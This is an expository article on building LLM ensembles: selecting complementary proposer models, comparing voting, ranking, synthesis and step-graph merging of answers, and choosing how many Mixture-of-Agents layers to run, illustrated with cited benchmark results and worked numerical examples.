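A builder wants to know how much a model adds to the ones already chosen, which accuracy and diversity measure only indirectly. In *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this directly. They paired each of eight models with five prompts and treated the 40 pairs as separate proposers. There are 658,008 ways to choose five proposers from 40, far too many to test, so their methods build a group one member at a time.

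The most thorough of these, model-first greedy, uses 400 questions with known answers:

1. Every proposer answers every question, and the builder stores the answers.
2. For each of the eight models in turn, the aggregator answers the questions using the group chosen so far plus one answer from that model. The builder picks at random which of the model's five prompts supplies the answer to each question.
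3. The builder finds the model that gives the aggregator the highest accuracy, and adds that model with its best-scoring prompt to the group.
4. The builder repeats steps 2 and 3 until the group has five members.

This takes 8 × 400 × 5 = 16,000 aggregator calls. Zhang and colleagues also tested two methods that need fewer aggregator calls. Truth-prediction greedy needs none. It trains a small classifier to predict the right answer from the group's answers, and adds the proposers that most improve its predictions. Oracle-surrogate greedy uses 1,200 calls to measure how often the aggregator is right for each number of correct inputs, from zero to five. It then uses those rates to estimate each group's score. Both methods test a candidate in groups filled out at random to the final size, because a proposer that helps a small group can hurt a larger one.

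The table shows accuracy on AIME problems converted to multiple choice, on CLadder (yes/no questions about cause and effect) and on MMLU-Pro. The average also includes a second run of each benchmark without the strongest model.

| Proposers given to the aggregator | AIME | CLadder | MMLU-Pro | Average of six runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate model, all five prompts | 34.9% | 78.6% | 72.2% | 60.8% |
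| Five most accurate proposers | 37.7% | 77.7% | 74.6% | 61.8% |
| Best prompt for each model | 58.0% | 75.7% | 73.7% | 68.1% |
| All 40 proposers | 65.8% | 80.1% | 72.4% | 71.4% |
| Truth-prediction greedy | 61.1% | 76.2% | 75.5% | 68.2% |
| Oracle-surrogate greedy | 60.7% | 75.2% | 76.5% | 67.9% |
| Model-first greedy | 65.4% | 81.2% | 73.8% | 72.5% |

Model-first greedy had the best average, about one point higher than giving the aggregator all 40 answers, and it used only five answers on each new question. The methods that needed less computation did no better on average than taking the best prompt for each model, which needs no special algorithm. Most of the benefit of careful selection therefore seems to come from testing candidates with the aggregator itself.

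In an artificial example from the paper, no ranking of proposers that ignores the aggregator's own knowledge would find the best pair. Two proposers are each right 80% of the time, while two others look like coin flips. The aggregator has its own yes/no clue, and the true answer is "yes" exactly when an odd number of the clue and the two coin-flip answers are "yes". An ideal aggregator is always right when it receives the two coin-flip answers, but no other pair gets it above 90%.

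The measured gains may not carry over to current systems. Most of the models date from 2024 and 2025, and Zhang and colleagues turned off step-by-step reasoning to save money. They also tried two aggregators on each benchmark and reported the better one.

### Selection by mutual information

In February 2026, Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, proposed a method that needs only stored answers. It uses mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

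I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Y is the correct answer and X is a model's answer. H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y in bits, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing X. If a statement is equally likely to be true or false, H(Y) is 1 bit. A model that is right 80% of the time on both true and false statements leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty, so it supplies 0.28 bits of information, while a coin flip supplies none. A second model that always gives the same answer as the first also supplies 0.28 bits by itself, but adds nothing once the first has answered.

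The algorithm starts with the most informative single model. At each later step, it adds the model j with the largest I(Y; Xⱼ | X_S), the extra information that j supplies once the answers of the current group S are known. To estimate this, the builder counts how often each combination of answers occurs with true statements and with false ones. The finished ensemble uses the same counts instead of a majority vote, returning the verdict that was most often correct for the combination of answers it received.

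Turkmen and colleagues proved that if the models' errors are independent, the k most accurate models form the best group of size k, so accuracy alone is enough to choose them. The proof uses the fact that a weaker model is statistically the same as a stronger one with some of its answers flipped at random. For example, flipping a third of the answers of a model with a 20% error rate produces a 40% error rate. Random flips can't add information, so replacing the weaker model with the stronger one never makes an ideal decision rule less accurate.

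Real models' errors are correlated, so the method doesn't always pick the most accurate models. On MEDMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, the four most accurate models all came from OpenAI, but the algorithm chose GPT-5-chat and GPT-4.1, followed by Qwen3-235B, Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Another method, which rewarded accuracy and penalised agreement, chose as its third model GPT-4.1-nano, which ranked 11th of 12 in accuracy. Good models often agree because they are both right, so penalising agreement can favour worse models.

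The gains were small. The five chosen models had an error rate of 16.3% on MEDMCQA, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. On MMLU, the four chosen models had an error rate of 14.4%, compared with 15.0% for the four most accurate. GPT-5-chat alone had an error rate of 16.9% on MEDMCQA in the run for which Turkmen and colleagues list the chosen models, so the five most accurate models together were no better than one call to the best of them.

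The method also used far more labelled data than Zhang and colleagues' 400 questions. Turkmen and colleagues turned each exam question into one true and one false statement, and estimated the counts from 80% of the results, or about 6,700 labelled statements for MEDMCQA and 8,000 for MMLU. The amount of data needed grows quickly with the number of models, because five models can produce 32 combinations of true/false answers and 12 can produce 4,096, many of which rarely or never appear in the labelled data. On MMLU, the ensemble's error rate rose to about 17.1% when it used all 13 models, which was higher than the error rate of GPT-4.1 alone.

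### A selection procedure

These results support starting with the best single model and making every other model earn its place:

1. Collect a few hundred labelled questions from the real task, set some aside for a final check, and store every candidate's answers to the rest.
2. Identify the most accurate model and score a group made of repeated samples from it. A mixed group has to beat this score.
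3. Shortlist the models that come close to the best one, preferably from different developers. The tests do not settle how close is close enough. A gap of about five points did harm in Li and colleagues' experiment, while Chen found a gain in a pool with a wider spread.
4. Add one model at a time, scoring the whole group with the aggregator or voting rule that the finished pipeline will use. Keep the model only if the score improves. For a vote, the stored answers are enough and this step costs no further calls.
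5. Compare the chosen group with the repeated samples on the questions set aside in step 1. The winner of many comparisons usually owes part of its score to luck.

With a few hundred questions, you can detect a bad addition more reliably than you can confirm a small improvement. Suppose exactly one of two groups is right on 10% of 400 questions. The standard error of the difference between their scores is then about 1.6 points, so a gain like Chen's 2.7 points could easily be due to chance.

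Step 4 can rule out a weaker model, as in the following example. Models A, B and C are each right on 85% of 1,000 yes/no questions, with independent errors, and their majority vote is right on 939. The builder considers adding D, which is right on 60% of the questions and whose errors are also independent. Four voters can tie, and the builder settles ties by using A's answer.

D can change the result only when B and C agree with each other and disagree with A. If D then gives the same answer as A, the vote is tied and A's answer stands. B and C are right on about 108 of these questions, and A is right on about 19. D agrees with A on 43 of the 108, which makes correct results wrong, and on 11 of the 19, which makes wrong results correct. The score therefore falls from 939 to 907.

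To raise the score, D would have to answer more than 108 of those 127 questions correctly. If its errors are independent, that requires an overall accuracy above 85%, higher than any existing member's. A model with lower overall accuracy could still help if it did well on those questions, and the builder can check this in the stored answers before adding it.

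## Combining the answers

A builder can combine the proposers' answers by voting, by having a model rank them, by free synthesis or by structured merging. A vote can give more weight to more reliable or more confident models. Structured merging breaks the reasoning behind each answer into steps, joins the steps that several answers share, and returns the answer with the most support. Only free synthesis can return an answer that no proposer gave, because the other three methods select from the proposers' answers.

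### One question with five candidate answers

A shop takes 20% off a $50 coat, then adds 10% tax to the reduced price. The discount lowers the price to $40 and the tax adds $4, so the customer pays $44. A model that subtracts the 10% tax from the 20% discount takes 10% off $50 and gets $45. The table shows how each method handles three possible sets of answers.

| Method | Right answer in the majority (44, 44, 44, 45, 40) | Right answer in the minority (44, 44, 45, 45, 45) | Right answer absent (45, 45, 45, 40, 38.50) |
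|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 44 | 45 | 45 |
| Weighted vote | 44, unless one wrong model outweighs the three right ones together | 44 only if the two right models outweigh the other three | Always wrong |
| Ranking by a model | 44 if the ranker prefers a right solution | 44 if the ranker prefers a right solution | Always wrong |
| Free synthesis | Usually 44, but the aggregator can introduce an error | 44 if the aggregator spots the mistake | Can be 44, but often repeats a wrong answer |
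| Structured merging | Usually 44 | 44 if the right solutions share more of their steps than the wrong ones do | Always wrong |

In the last column, the proposer that answered $40 calculated the discount correctly but left out the tax. The one that answered $38.50 took off 30% by mistake, then added the tax correctly. An aggregator could reach $44 by combining the correct step from each solution. It could also solve the problem itself without using any of the five answers, and its final answer would be the same.

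### What an aggregator gains from reading the candidates

To separate these two explanations, Farmanfarmaian (2026), in *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, had Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 answer the same competition problems with and without four candidate solutions to read. The 472 sets of candidates were for problems from the 2025 AIME and HMMT contests and were grouped by how many candidates were right.

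| Right candidates (of four) | Synthesis | Fresh attempt | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 27.7% | 0% |
| One | 67.2% | 43.0% | 15.6% |
| Two or more | 88.7% | 59.7% | 96.0% |

The aggregator was right 15.5% of the time when every candidate was wrong, but the same model did better without the candidates. It averaged about 1,700 tokens when it had them, against 8,300 for a fresh attempt, so it may have been reviewing the candidates instead of solving the problem.

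Synthesis had its clearest advantage over voting when only one candidate was right, when a vote can succeed only by winning a tie-break. Synthesis also scored higher than a fresh attempt in those cases, but that difference was not statistically significant. When two or more candidates were right, voting scored higher than synthesis and needed no further model call, though the difference in scores was again not significant. These results come from one small model and 60 problems, and the test cut off each candidate solution at its first answer.

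The aggregator copied many of its errors from the candidates. When all the candidates were wrong, 85% to 89% of its wrong answers matched one of theirs, depending on the contest. Some of this overlap is coincidence, because wrong answers from fresh attempts also matched one of the candidates' answers 37% to 51% of the time. In a separate test, replacing a candidate's stated answer with a different wrong value made the model 6.8 percentage points more likely to give that value. Farmanfarmaian did not measure whether fluent mistakes were more persuasive than clumsy ones.

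Copying may not explain all of the harm. Hiding the candidates' stated answers did not improve accuracy, and when the model was shown solutions to unrelated problems, its accuracy was 16.4 points lower than on a fresh attempt, so a long, distracting prompt may cause some of the harm. The aggregator also lost right answers, failing in about a third of the sets with one right candidate and 11% of those with two or more.

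The model could combine partial solutions when the task required it. In an artificial test, the answer was the sum of two numbers, each of which appeared in a different wrong solution. The model, acting as aggregator, was right 76.7% of the time when it was given the solutions and never without them. How often it combines partial solutions on ordinary problems is unknown.

### Training an aggregator to recover minority answers

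Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, trained an aggregator called AggLM to find right answers that a vote would miss:

1. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 128 solutions to each of about 40,000 mathematics problems, and the researchers divided these into sets of eight.
2. They labelled a set "hard" if its most common answer was wrong and "easy" if it was right. They kept all the hard sets and added half as many easy ones.
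3. A second copy of Qwen3-1.7B read each set and wrote a final answer, earning a reward of 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong.
4. Reinforcement learning then made the kinds of response that earned rewards more likely.

Step 2 balances hard and easy sets because training on hard sets alone gives the model few rewards to learn from, while too many easy sets give it little practice at rejecting the majority answer. Averaged over four mathematics contests, the aggregator scored 41.5% before training, 41.7% after training on hard sets alone, 43.0% with every easy set included, and 46.5% with the mixture in step 2.

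The next table shows scores averaged over the same four contests. Each method worked from eight solutions. Both aggregators were versions of Qwen3-1.7B, and the ranker was AceMath-72B, a much larger model trained to score mathematics solutions.

| Method | Solutions from Qwen3-1.7B | Solutions from Qwen3-8B | Solutions from Qwen3-1.7B with extended reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 33.0% | 57.8% | 7.9% |
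| Majority vote | 42.4% | 65.3% | 12.4% |
| Ranking by AceMath-72B | 37.1% | 58.6% | 16.0% |
| Untrained aggregator | 41.5% | 65.7% | 18.7% |
| AggLM | 46.5% | 68.9% | 19.9% |
| At least one of eight right | 54.7% | 74.1% | 21.9% |

AggLM beat voting by 3.6 to 7.5 points, even when the solutions came from a model larger than itself. The untrained aggregator roughly matched voting in the first two columns, so an extra model call brought little benefit there. Ranking was worse than voting except when the solutions were poor.

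The fair comparison for the last column depends on whether the aggregator reasoned at length before answering. If it did, as in the paper's printed examples, it should be compared with the same model reasoning alone, which averaged 33.0%. Reading eight poor solutions would then have cut its accuracy by almost half, which is consistent with Farmanfarmaian's result.

AggLM's advantage over voting was largest when few candidates agreed. When most agreed, the two methods did about equally well. A builder could therefore accept a clear majority and call the aggregator only when the vote is split, though these experiments did not test that combination.

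Zhao and colleagues give one example in which AggLM reached the right answer, 510, when every candidate was wrong. AggLM calculated 510, and its output then raised the possibility of switching to 508, a candidate's answer, because the two differed. Zhao and colleagues do not report how often AggLM found the right answer when all the candidates were wrong. Farmanfarmaian notes that the developers of SSA, another trained aggregator from 2025, attributed most of its apparent recoveries to formatting problems that had made the scoring program miss a right answer among the candidates.

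### The choice of aggregator

In the 2024 Mixture-of-Agents tests, Wang and colleagues gave the same six proposers' answers to different aggregators. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval ranged from 41.5% with dbrx-instruct to 61.3% with Qwen1.5-110B-Chat. A model's score when answering by itself was a poor guide to how well it aggregated. WizardLM-8x22B scored 51.3% by itself and only 52.9% as the aggregator, while Qwen1.5-72B-Chat rose from 36.6% to 59.3%. Builders should therefore test candidate aggregators on real sets of proposals.

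Jang, Li and Cohan (2025), in *YaleNLP @ PerAnsSumm 2025*, found a similar effect on medical forum posts. The first task was to find passages and label them by type, such as cause, suggestion or experience. With the earlier models' outputs held fixed, the score was 0.40 with GPT-4o mini as aggregator and 0.51 with Llama-3.3-70B. On the second task, summarising those passages, scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.37. A single call to GPT-4o beat the best of these pipelines on both tasks, scoring 0.57 and 0.42.

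The aggregator can also be a stronger model than the proposers. In *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (Lee, Yen and colleagues, 2026), GLM-4.7-Flash researched each question eight times, using web searches and other tools. The aggregator, AggAgent, could search the full records of all eight runs instead of reading only the final answers. Using the larger MiniMax-M2.5 as the aggregator generally raised scores. On one set of search questions, it got more questions right than the eight runs did between them, so it must have correctly answered some that every run got wrong. The paper gives examples of such recoveries but not their rate.

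### When to select and when to synthesise

Wang and colleagues found that synthesizing the six proposals worked clearly better than having the aggregator model pick the best one. Their test used open-ended requests, where combining good points from several proposals can improve an answer. Short factual answers contain less to combine. Lee and colleagues found that AggAgent did much better on long research reports when it wrote a new answer than when it had to choose one run's answer. The difference was smaller for search questions, where a run was usually clearly right or wrong.

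Their results for eight runs of MiniMax-M2.5 show the same contrast. On BrowseComp, a set of difficult web-search questions, choosing the answer with the highest self-reported confidence and synthesis from the final answers both scored 70.7%, while AggAgent scored 71.3%. On HealthBench-Hard, which grades long medical answers against checklists, choosing by confidence scored 8.8, below the 9.7 for a single run. Synthesis from the final answers scored 21.8 and AggAgent 24.5.

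Weighting votes can raise or lower accuracy, depending on where the weights come from. On BrowseComp, weighting MiniMax-M2.5's votes by its stated confidence raised accuracy from 60.7% to 66.7%. In Zhao and colleagues' main test, weighting votes by AceMath-72B's scores lowered average accuracy from 42.4% to 36.6%.

Some developers forbid synthesis when a task has one definite answer. In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026), the aggregator must pick an existing attempt by number, because freer versions tended to solve the problem again and give a new, often wrong, answer. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a solver for visual puzzles whose judges may write a new answer, but they write the grid directly rather than a program that produces it, so the solver can't run its usual program checks.

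The main danger in combining longer answers is losing correct detail. Lee and colleagues tested a method that summarises each run before combining them. With GLM-4.7-Flash, it scored 31.7 on a set of open-ended research tasks, below the 37.5 for a single run without aggregation. AggAgent, which could look up the original records, scored 45.3. In a single example from *KARL* (2026), a merged answer was better than any of the candidates and included a point found in only 40% of them.

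### Aggregating repeatedly

A pipeline can also aggregate many times. In Recursive Self-Aggregation (RSA), which Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*, introduced, one model acts as both proposer and aggregator. In the main tests it worked as follows:

1. The model writes 16 solutions.
2. The program draws 16 random groups of four from these solutions, and a solution can appear in several groups.
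3. The model reads each group and writes an improved solution, which gives 16 new ones.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 ten times, then picks one of the final solutions at random.

The random groups help preserve different approaches. If the model read the same four solutions each time, one mistake could quickly spread to all of its answers. A larger pool is more likely to contain a right answer, but that answer takes more rounds to spread.

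The researchers compared RSA with voting over the same number of generated solutions, although RSA also has to read the candidates. With Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, RSA scored 73.2% on AIME 2025, against 68.3% for voting, and 47.6% on HMMT 2025, against 35.0%. Voting scored slightly higher on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions (48.2% to 47.4%). A single round of aggregation scored only 56.5% on AIME. RSA also raised the score of a stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash, from 37.8% to 59.3% on the ARC-AGI-2 visual puzzles.

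Most of the gain seems to come from spreading correct answers already in the pool. On the mathematics tests, the share of problems with at least one correct solution stayed fairly stable from round to round, while the average accuracy of the solutions rose towards it. If RSA had often solved problems for which all 16 solutions were wrong, that share should have risen. On programming problems, the share fell by 6 to 8 points, so repeated aggregation sometimes eliminated every correct program.

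Ordinary reinforcement learning on single solutions made RSA worse in four of five tests. When the researchers added training examples that contained four candidate solutions, the model beat the ordinarily trained version in all five tests.

Other systems use fewer rounds. A Gemini-based agent in *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) merges four solutions to a physics problem in two rounds. Its developers argue that a model can more easily spot which of two conflicting solutions is wrong than judge a single solution in isolation. The pipeline in *SciMaster* (Chai, Tang and colleagues, 2025) combines synthesis with selection. It writes five solutions, criticises and corrects each one, rewrites them as five new solutions, and picks the best. Using DeepSeek-R1-0528, it scored 32.1% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, in July 2025.

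### Merging the reasoning step by step

*Reasoning Consensus*, from July 2026, uses agreement on the reasoning as well as on the answer. Four small models each write three solutions. A larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, breaks these into steps and records which earlier steps each one depends on. The program groups steps with similar meanings, and the larger model checks each group. The result is a graph that links facts to intermediate steps and then to the competing answers. The weight of a step is:

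W(c) = α(c) × max φ(h)

Here α(c) is the share of solutions that contain step c. Different solutions may support the same step with different sets of earlier steps. For each such set h, φ(h) is the average weight of the steps in it, and the formula uses the largest of these averages. A basic fact has no earlier steps, so its weight is α(c). The method returns the answer with the greatest weight.

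In the coat example, suppose two solutions correctly answer $44 and three answer $45. All five state the facts in the question, so those facts have a weight of 1. For simplicity, suppose each answer depends on one intermediate step. If both correct solutions use the same step, its weight is 2/5 × 1 = 0.4, and the weight of the answer $44 is 2/5 × 0.4 = 0.16. If the three wrong solutions each reach $45 through a different step, each step has a weight of 0.2 and the answer has a weight of 3/5 × 0.2 = 0.12, so the minority answer of $44 wins. If all three use the same wrong step, however, that step has a weight of 0.6, and $45 wins with a weight of 3/5 × 0.6 = 0.36.

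Across seven benchmarks, the method was right 69.4% of the time, compared with 69.0% for a vote among the same 12 solutions and 70.3% for Mixture-of-Agents. It used about four times as many tokens as voting and twice as many as Mixture-of-Agents. Over 4,857 trials, it corrected 110 of the vote's errors and introduced 91 new ones, a net gain of 19 that could be due to chance. It was more useful on tied votes, where it was right 49.4% of the time, compared with 40.9% for a random choice.

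The method's accuracy also depends on which model extracts the steps. Replacing Qwen3.8-27B with Qwen3-8B lowered accuracy from 69.9% to 68.3% in one run, below the 68.9% from voting. A builder who can run the larger model should also try it as an ordinary proposer or aggregator.

The graph may be more valuable to people who need to check an answer. In one tax-law question, eight of 12 solutions were wrong because they misidentified the taxpayer, and the graph showed the step where they diverged from the other four. In a study, 18 volunteers found the key steps about as accurately with the graphs as with the full solutions and a vote tally, but took a median of 3.4 minutes per question instead of 5.1.

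### Learning which answer to trust

A builder can learn the weights from labelled questions instead of setting them by formula. In *Learning to Trust the Crowd* (January 2026), Kallem trained a small model to predict which of three language models' answers was right. The inputs included how similar the answers were, how confident each model was, how well it had done on similar questions, and how another language model rated its reasoning. The best version was a graph attention network, which links similar answers and learns how much each should affect the estimate for the others. It then returns the answer it estimates is most likely to be right.

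The three models were Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B. The method answered 60.3% of questions correctly, averaged over four benchmarks with 200 test questions each. The best single model for each benchmark averaged 55.6%, and a majority vote averaged 52.2%. Logistic regression, a much simpler method, reached about 58% with the same kinds of input, so about half of the gain over the best single model did not require a graph. Removing the similarity measures from another version lowered accuracy by 5.1 points, more than removing any other group of inputs.

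These results need independent confirmation. One case study describes two models giving a cautious, truthful answer while "most models" repeat a myth, which is impossible because the pool has only three models. The method also depends on which models are in the pool, so replacing one requires collecting new answers and retraining the selector.

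## Setting the number of layers by validation gains

After choosing the proposers and a way to combine their answers, a builder must decide how many layers to run. Each extra layer adds several model calls and can't start until the previous layer has finished, so users pay more and wait longer. In published tests, the accuracy of some pipelines peaks at two or three layers and then falls, while others are still improving slowly after eight or nine.

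### Accuracy at different depths

In June 2026, Ping and colleagues tested standard Mixture-of-Agents pipelines with one to nine layers. Each layer contained Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen2.5-7B was also the final aggregator, which they did not count as a layer. The table shows accuracy on MATH, MMLU-redux (the corrected version of MMLU), the formal logic questions from MMLU, CRUX and HellaSwag (a test of common sense).

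| Benchmark | Layer 1 | Peak | Layer 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 65.0% | 70.0% (layer 3) | 61.0% |
| MMLU-redux | 61.5% | 61.5% (layer 1) | 52.4% |
| Formal logic | 44.2% | 51.0% (layer 3) | 42.8% |
| CRUX | 54.0% | 57.5% (layer 3) | 51.0% |
| HellaSwag | 73.5% | 76.8% (layer 3) | 70.8% |

Nine layers scored lower than one on every benchmark, and on MMLU-redux each added layer lowered the score. On MATH, widening the layers worked better than adding more of them for the same number of calls. Three layers of eight models and eight layers of three models both need 25 calls, including the aggregator, but the first scored 72.1% and the second 62.5%. Each curve falls at every step after its peak. Repeated tests of language models are rarely so regular, so the exact figures need confirmation.

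Stronger models lost much less. *Attention-MoA* (Wen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) ran standard Mixture-of-Agents with Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3.1 as proposers and Claude as the aggregator. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 84.60% with one layer, 87.58% with two, 88.56% with three, 88.50% with four and 87.89% with five. The drop from three layers to five amounts to about five of the 805 instructions, too few to establish a real decline. But the last two layers brought no benefit and raised token use from about 287,000 to 523,000 per query.

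On the medical forum tasks, Jang and colleagues found that two layers worked best. With a mixture of Llama and Qwen proposers, the overall score was 0.359 with one layer, 0.438 with two and 0.405 with three. However, the layers had different functions. The second checked the proposers' output for consistency, and the third was meant to remove unsupported statements. The drop at the third layer may therefore have occurred because that layer removed too much, and it is weak evidence about the effect of a third round of ordinary aggregation.

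By contrast, Xie, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *RMoA* that standard Mixture-of-Agents improved with depth on MATH-500, a sample of 500 MATH problems. With six proposers in each layer, accuracy rose from 75.6% at layer 1 to 79.1% at layer 7 and stayed there at layer 8. This result conflicts with the same paper's description of standard Mixture-of-Agents as declining with depth on the full MATH set.

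The choice of proposers may explain part of the difference from Ping and colleagues' results. Xie and colleagues generally filled every layer with copies of one model, while Ping and colleagues mixed three. When Xie and colleagues tested single models on MATH, Qwen2.5-7B scored 74.9% and Llama-3.1-8B scored 48.2%. A pipeline that mixes these two models passes many more wrong answers to each new layer than one that uses only Qwen.

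### Why accuracy falls, and three remedies

Ping and colleagues give three causes for the decline:

- Errors compound. Each layer copies all of its answers into the next prompt, including the wrong ones, and later models build on them.
- Good early answers disappear, because each model reads only the previous layer's answers.
- Diversity shrinks. Models that read the same text tend to converge on one line of reasoning, and a shared mistake then has no competing answer to expose it.

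RMoA, the design that Xie and colleagues proposed in May 2025, mainly targets the loss of earlier information. It borrows the idea of a residual connection from image-recognition networks, in which a layer's input skips ahead and joins its output. At each layer, RMoA works as follows:

1. A small model converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that a program can measure how similar any two answers are.
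2. The program keeps three answers. It starts with the one least similar to the rest on average, then repeatedly adds the answer that least resembles those it has already kept.
3. A language model compares these answers with the previous layer's and lists the differences, such as new errors, missing details or added information.
4. The next layer receives the previous answers together with this list of differences. At the end, an aggregator uses both to write the final answer.

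With Qwen2.5-7B in every role, accuracy on MATH rose from 75.3% at layer 1 to 77.0% at layer 2, but was only 77.2% at layer 6. On CRUX, it rose more steadily, from 57.1% to 61.0%. Removing the comparison in step 3 lowered accuracy by 1.3 points on MATH, 1.6 on CRUX and 0.2 on MMLU-redux. Step 2 favours unusual answers whether or not they are right.

RMoA did not transfer well to Wen and colleagues' stronger models, where it levelled off at a win rate of 78.3%, about ten points below standard Mixture-of-Agents.

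Attention-MoA, Wen and colleagues' own design, adds peer critique within each layer. Every model answers, then suggests improvements to every answer, including its own. Each model revises its answer using the suggestions it received, and an aggregator merges the revised answers. From the second layer onward, another call combines the result with the outputs of all earlier layers. The win rate was 89.48% with one layer and 91.15% with five. The first layer therefore provided most of the advantage over the standard design, and the other four added 1.67 points while raising token use from 204,000 to nearly 1.2 million per query.

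To check whether critique corrects errors, Wen and colleagues had Claude 4.5 Sonnet compare Qwen-Max's first-layer answers before and after revision. Claude found that the revision had corrected a significant error in 46 of the 805 answers and otherwise improved another 107. The published categories do not include answers that became worse, so these figures measure only improvements.

Ping and colleagues' ReM-MoA keeps a ranked memory of every answer from every layer. A reviewer model reads each layer's answers side by side, scores them and explains each score. In a three-model layer, one model then receives the best and worst answers so far, another the two best, and the third the two worst as examples of what to avoid. This gives later models access to good early answers and keeps them from all reading the same text.

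Accuracy on MATH rose at every step, from 68.0% at layer 1 to 81.0% at layer 9, and on MMLU-redux it rose from 64.0% to 68.9%. When Ping and colleagues trained the reviewer to imitate GPT-5.5's judgements, accuracy at layer 9 was 84.0% on MATH and 70.2% on MMLU-redux. A nine-layer pipeline makes 37 calls per question, compared with 28 for the standard design. All these results come from models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

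Ping and colleagues also removed parts of the design one at a time. At layer 9, limiting the memory to the previous layer lowered the average score over the five benchmarks by 4.3 points. Giving all three models the same selection lowered it by 2.5 points, and removing the reviewer's explanations lowered it by 1.5. These results support two of the proposed causes, the loss of early answers and shrinking diversity. But the version limited to the previous layer still averaged 69.8%, far above the standard design's 55.6%. Most of the gain must come from features that none of these tests removed, such as the reviewer's ranking or the smaller number of answers that each model reads.

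### Repair and damage over many layers

The accounting for a single layer also helps to explain the shape of these curves. With a for the accuracy before a layer, r for its repair rate and d for its damage rate, the earlier formula can be rearranged as:

accuracy after the layer = r + (1 − r − d)a

Suppose every layer has the same two rates. Accuracy stops changing when the number of repaired answers equals the number of damaged ones, so that ad = (1 − a)r. Solving for a gives the limit:

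L = r/(r + d)

Each layer multiplies the distance from this limit by 1 − r − d. After t layers, starting from accuracy a₀, the accuracy is:

aₜ = L + (1 − r − d)ᵗ(a₀ − L)

With a repair rate of 40% and a damage rate of 5%, accuracy approaches a limit of 0.40/(0.40 + 0.05), or 88.9%. A pipeline that starts at 80% reaches 84.0%, 86.2%, 87.4% and 88.1% over four layers, with each gain 55% as large as the one before. A pipeline that starts at 95% falls towards the same limit, because the starting accuracy affects only how many layers it takes to get close.

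Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived an equivalent formula for a single model that revises its own answers. They measured the two rates in one round of revision and used them to predict five rounds. The predictions closely matched the results for eight models on eight datasets. When they artificially changed the starting accuracy, the final accuracy stayed the same. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MarkovScale*, reached the same limit for individual questions. Apart from a margin for modelling error, more rounds help with a question only if the model's initial chance of answering it correctly is below the limit for that question.

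A layered ensemble is less likely to have constant rates, because a model's chance of being right depends on how many right answers it reads. Farmanfarmaian's aggregator, for example, did far better when one candidate was right than when none were. If the models in a layer all give the same wrong answer, the next layer has no right answer to recover, and its repair rate drops.

The rise and fall in the standard MATH curve also means that at least one of the overall rates changed. If both were constant and r + d was less than 1, accuracy would move towards its limit without reversing. The example below starts with 800 right answers out of 1,000 and keeps the damage rate at 5%, while the repair rate falls from 40% to 10%.

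| Layer | Repair rate | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers damaged | Accuracy after the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 80 | 40 | 84.0% |
| 2 | 30% | 48 | 42 | 84.6% |
| 3 | 20% | 31 | 42 | 83.5% |
| 4 | 10% | 17 | 42 | 80.9% |

In this example, every layer puts the same share of right answers at risk, one in twenty, while the errors that the models can fix run out.

Repair rates could fall in this way because early layers fix the easy mistakes and leave the hard ones. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) offers indirect support. It reports that 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation mistakes, compared with 22% for DeepSeek, whose errors were more often in logic or problem setup. GPT-3.5 kept correcting errors through three rounds of reflection, reaching a correction rate of 68%, while DeepSeek's rate stalled at about 20% after the first round. This compares different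 models, so it doesn't directly show that one pipeline's repair rate falls from layer to layer.

Accuracy can stay flat across rounds even when each round turns many right answers wrong. In tests of RMoA on MATH without early stopping, Xie and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B turned between 4.9% and 5.9% of right answers wrong in each round from the second to the sixth. For GPT-4o, a much stronger model, the range was 4.0% to 5.2%. The Qwen pipeline finished at 77.1% accuracy. If its accuracy was about the same in the preceding rounds, each round must have corrected about 18% of the wrong answers to offset the new errors. On the 5,000 MATH problems, that means about 200 answers went from wrong to right in each round and about 200 went from right to wrong.

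### The procedure

Validation-gain stopping looks for the point at which another layer is no longer worth its cost. It is the rule that Tang and colleagues described for SMMR, with a threshold δ for the smallest worthwhile gain. A builder can apply it as follows:

1. Fix the proposers, aggregator, prompts, scoring method, threshold and maximum number of layers. Set aside a validation set and a separate test set.
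2. Score the best single model on the validation set. This is layer 0.
3. Run one layer and the final aggregator on every validation question, and store all the answers.
4. If the score has risen by more than δ, add another layer. The new layer can read the stored answers, so the earlier layers don't need to run again.
5. When a layer fails to raise the score by more than δ, discard it and keep the previous depth.
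6. Run the finished pipeline once on the test set and report that score.

Step 2 matters because published curves usually begin at layer 1, which can already score lower than a single model. In Xie and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-7B scored 69.9% on MMLU-redux by itself. With one layer, Ping and colleagues' standard pipeline scored 61.5% using the same model as its aggregator. The two groups may have used different prompts, but given the gap, the right number of layers for this benchmark may have been zero.

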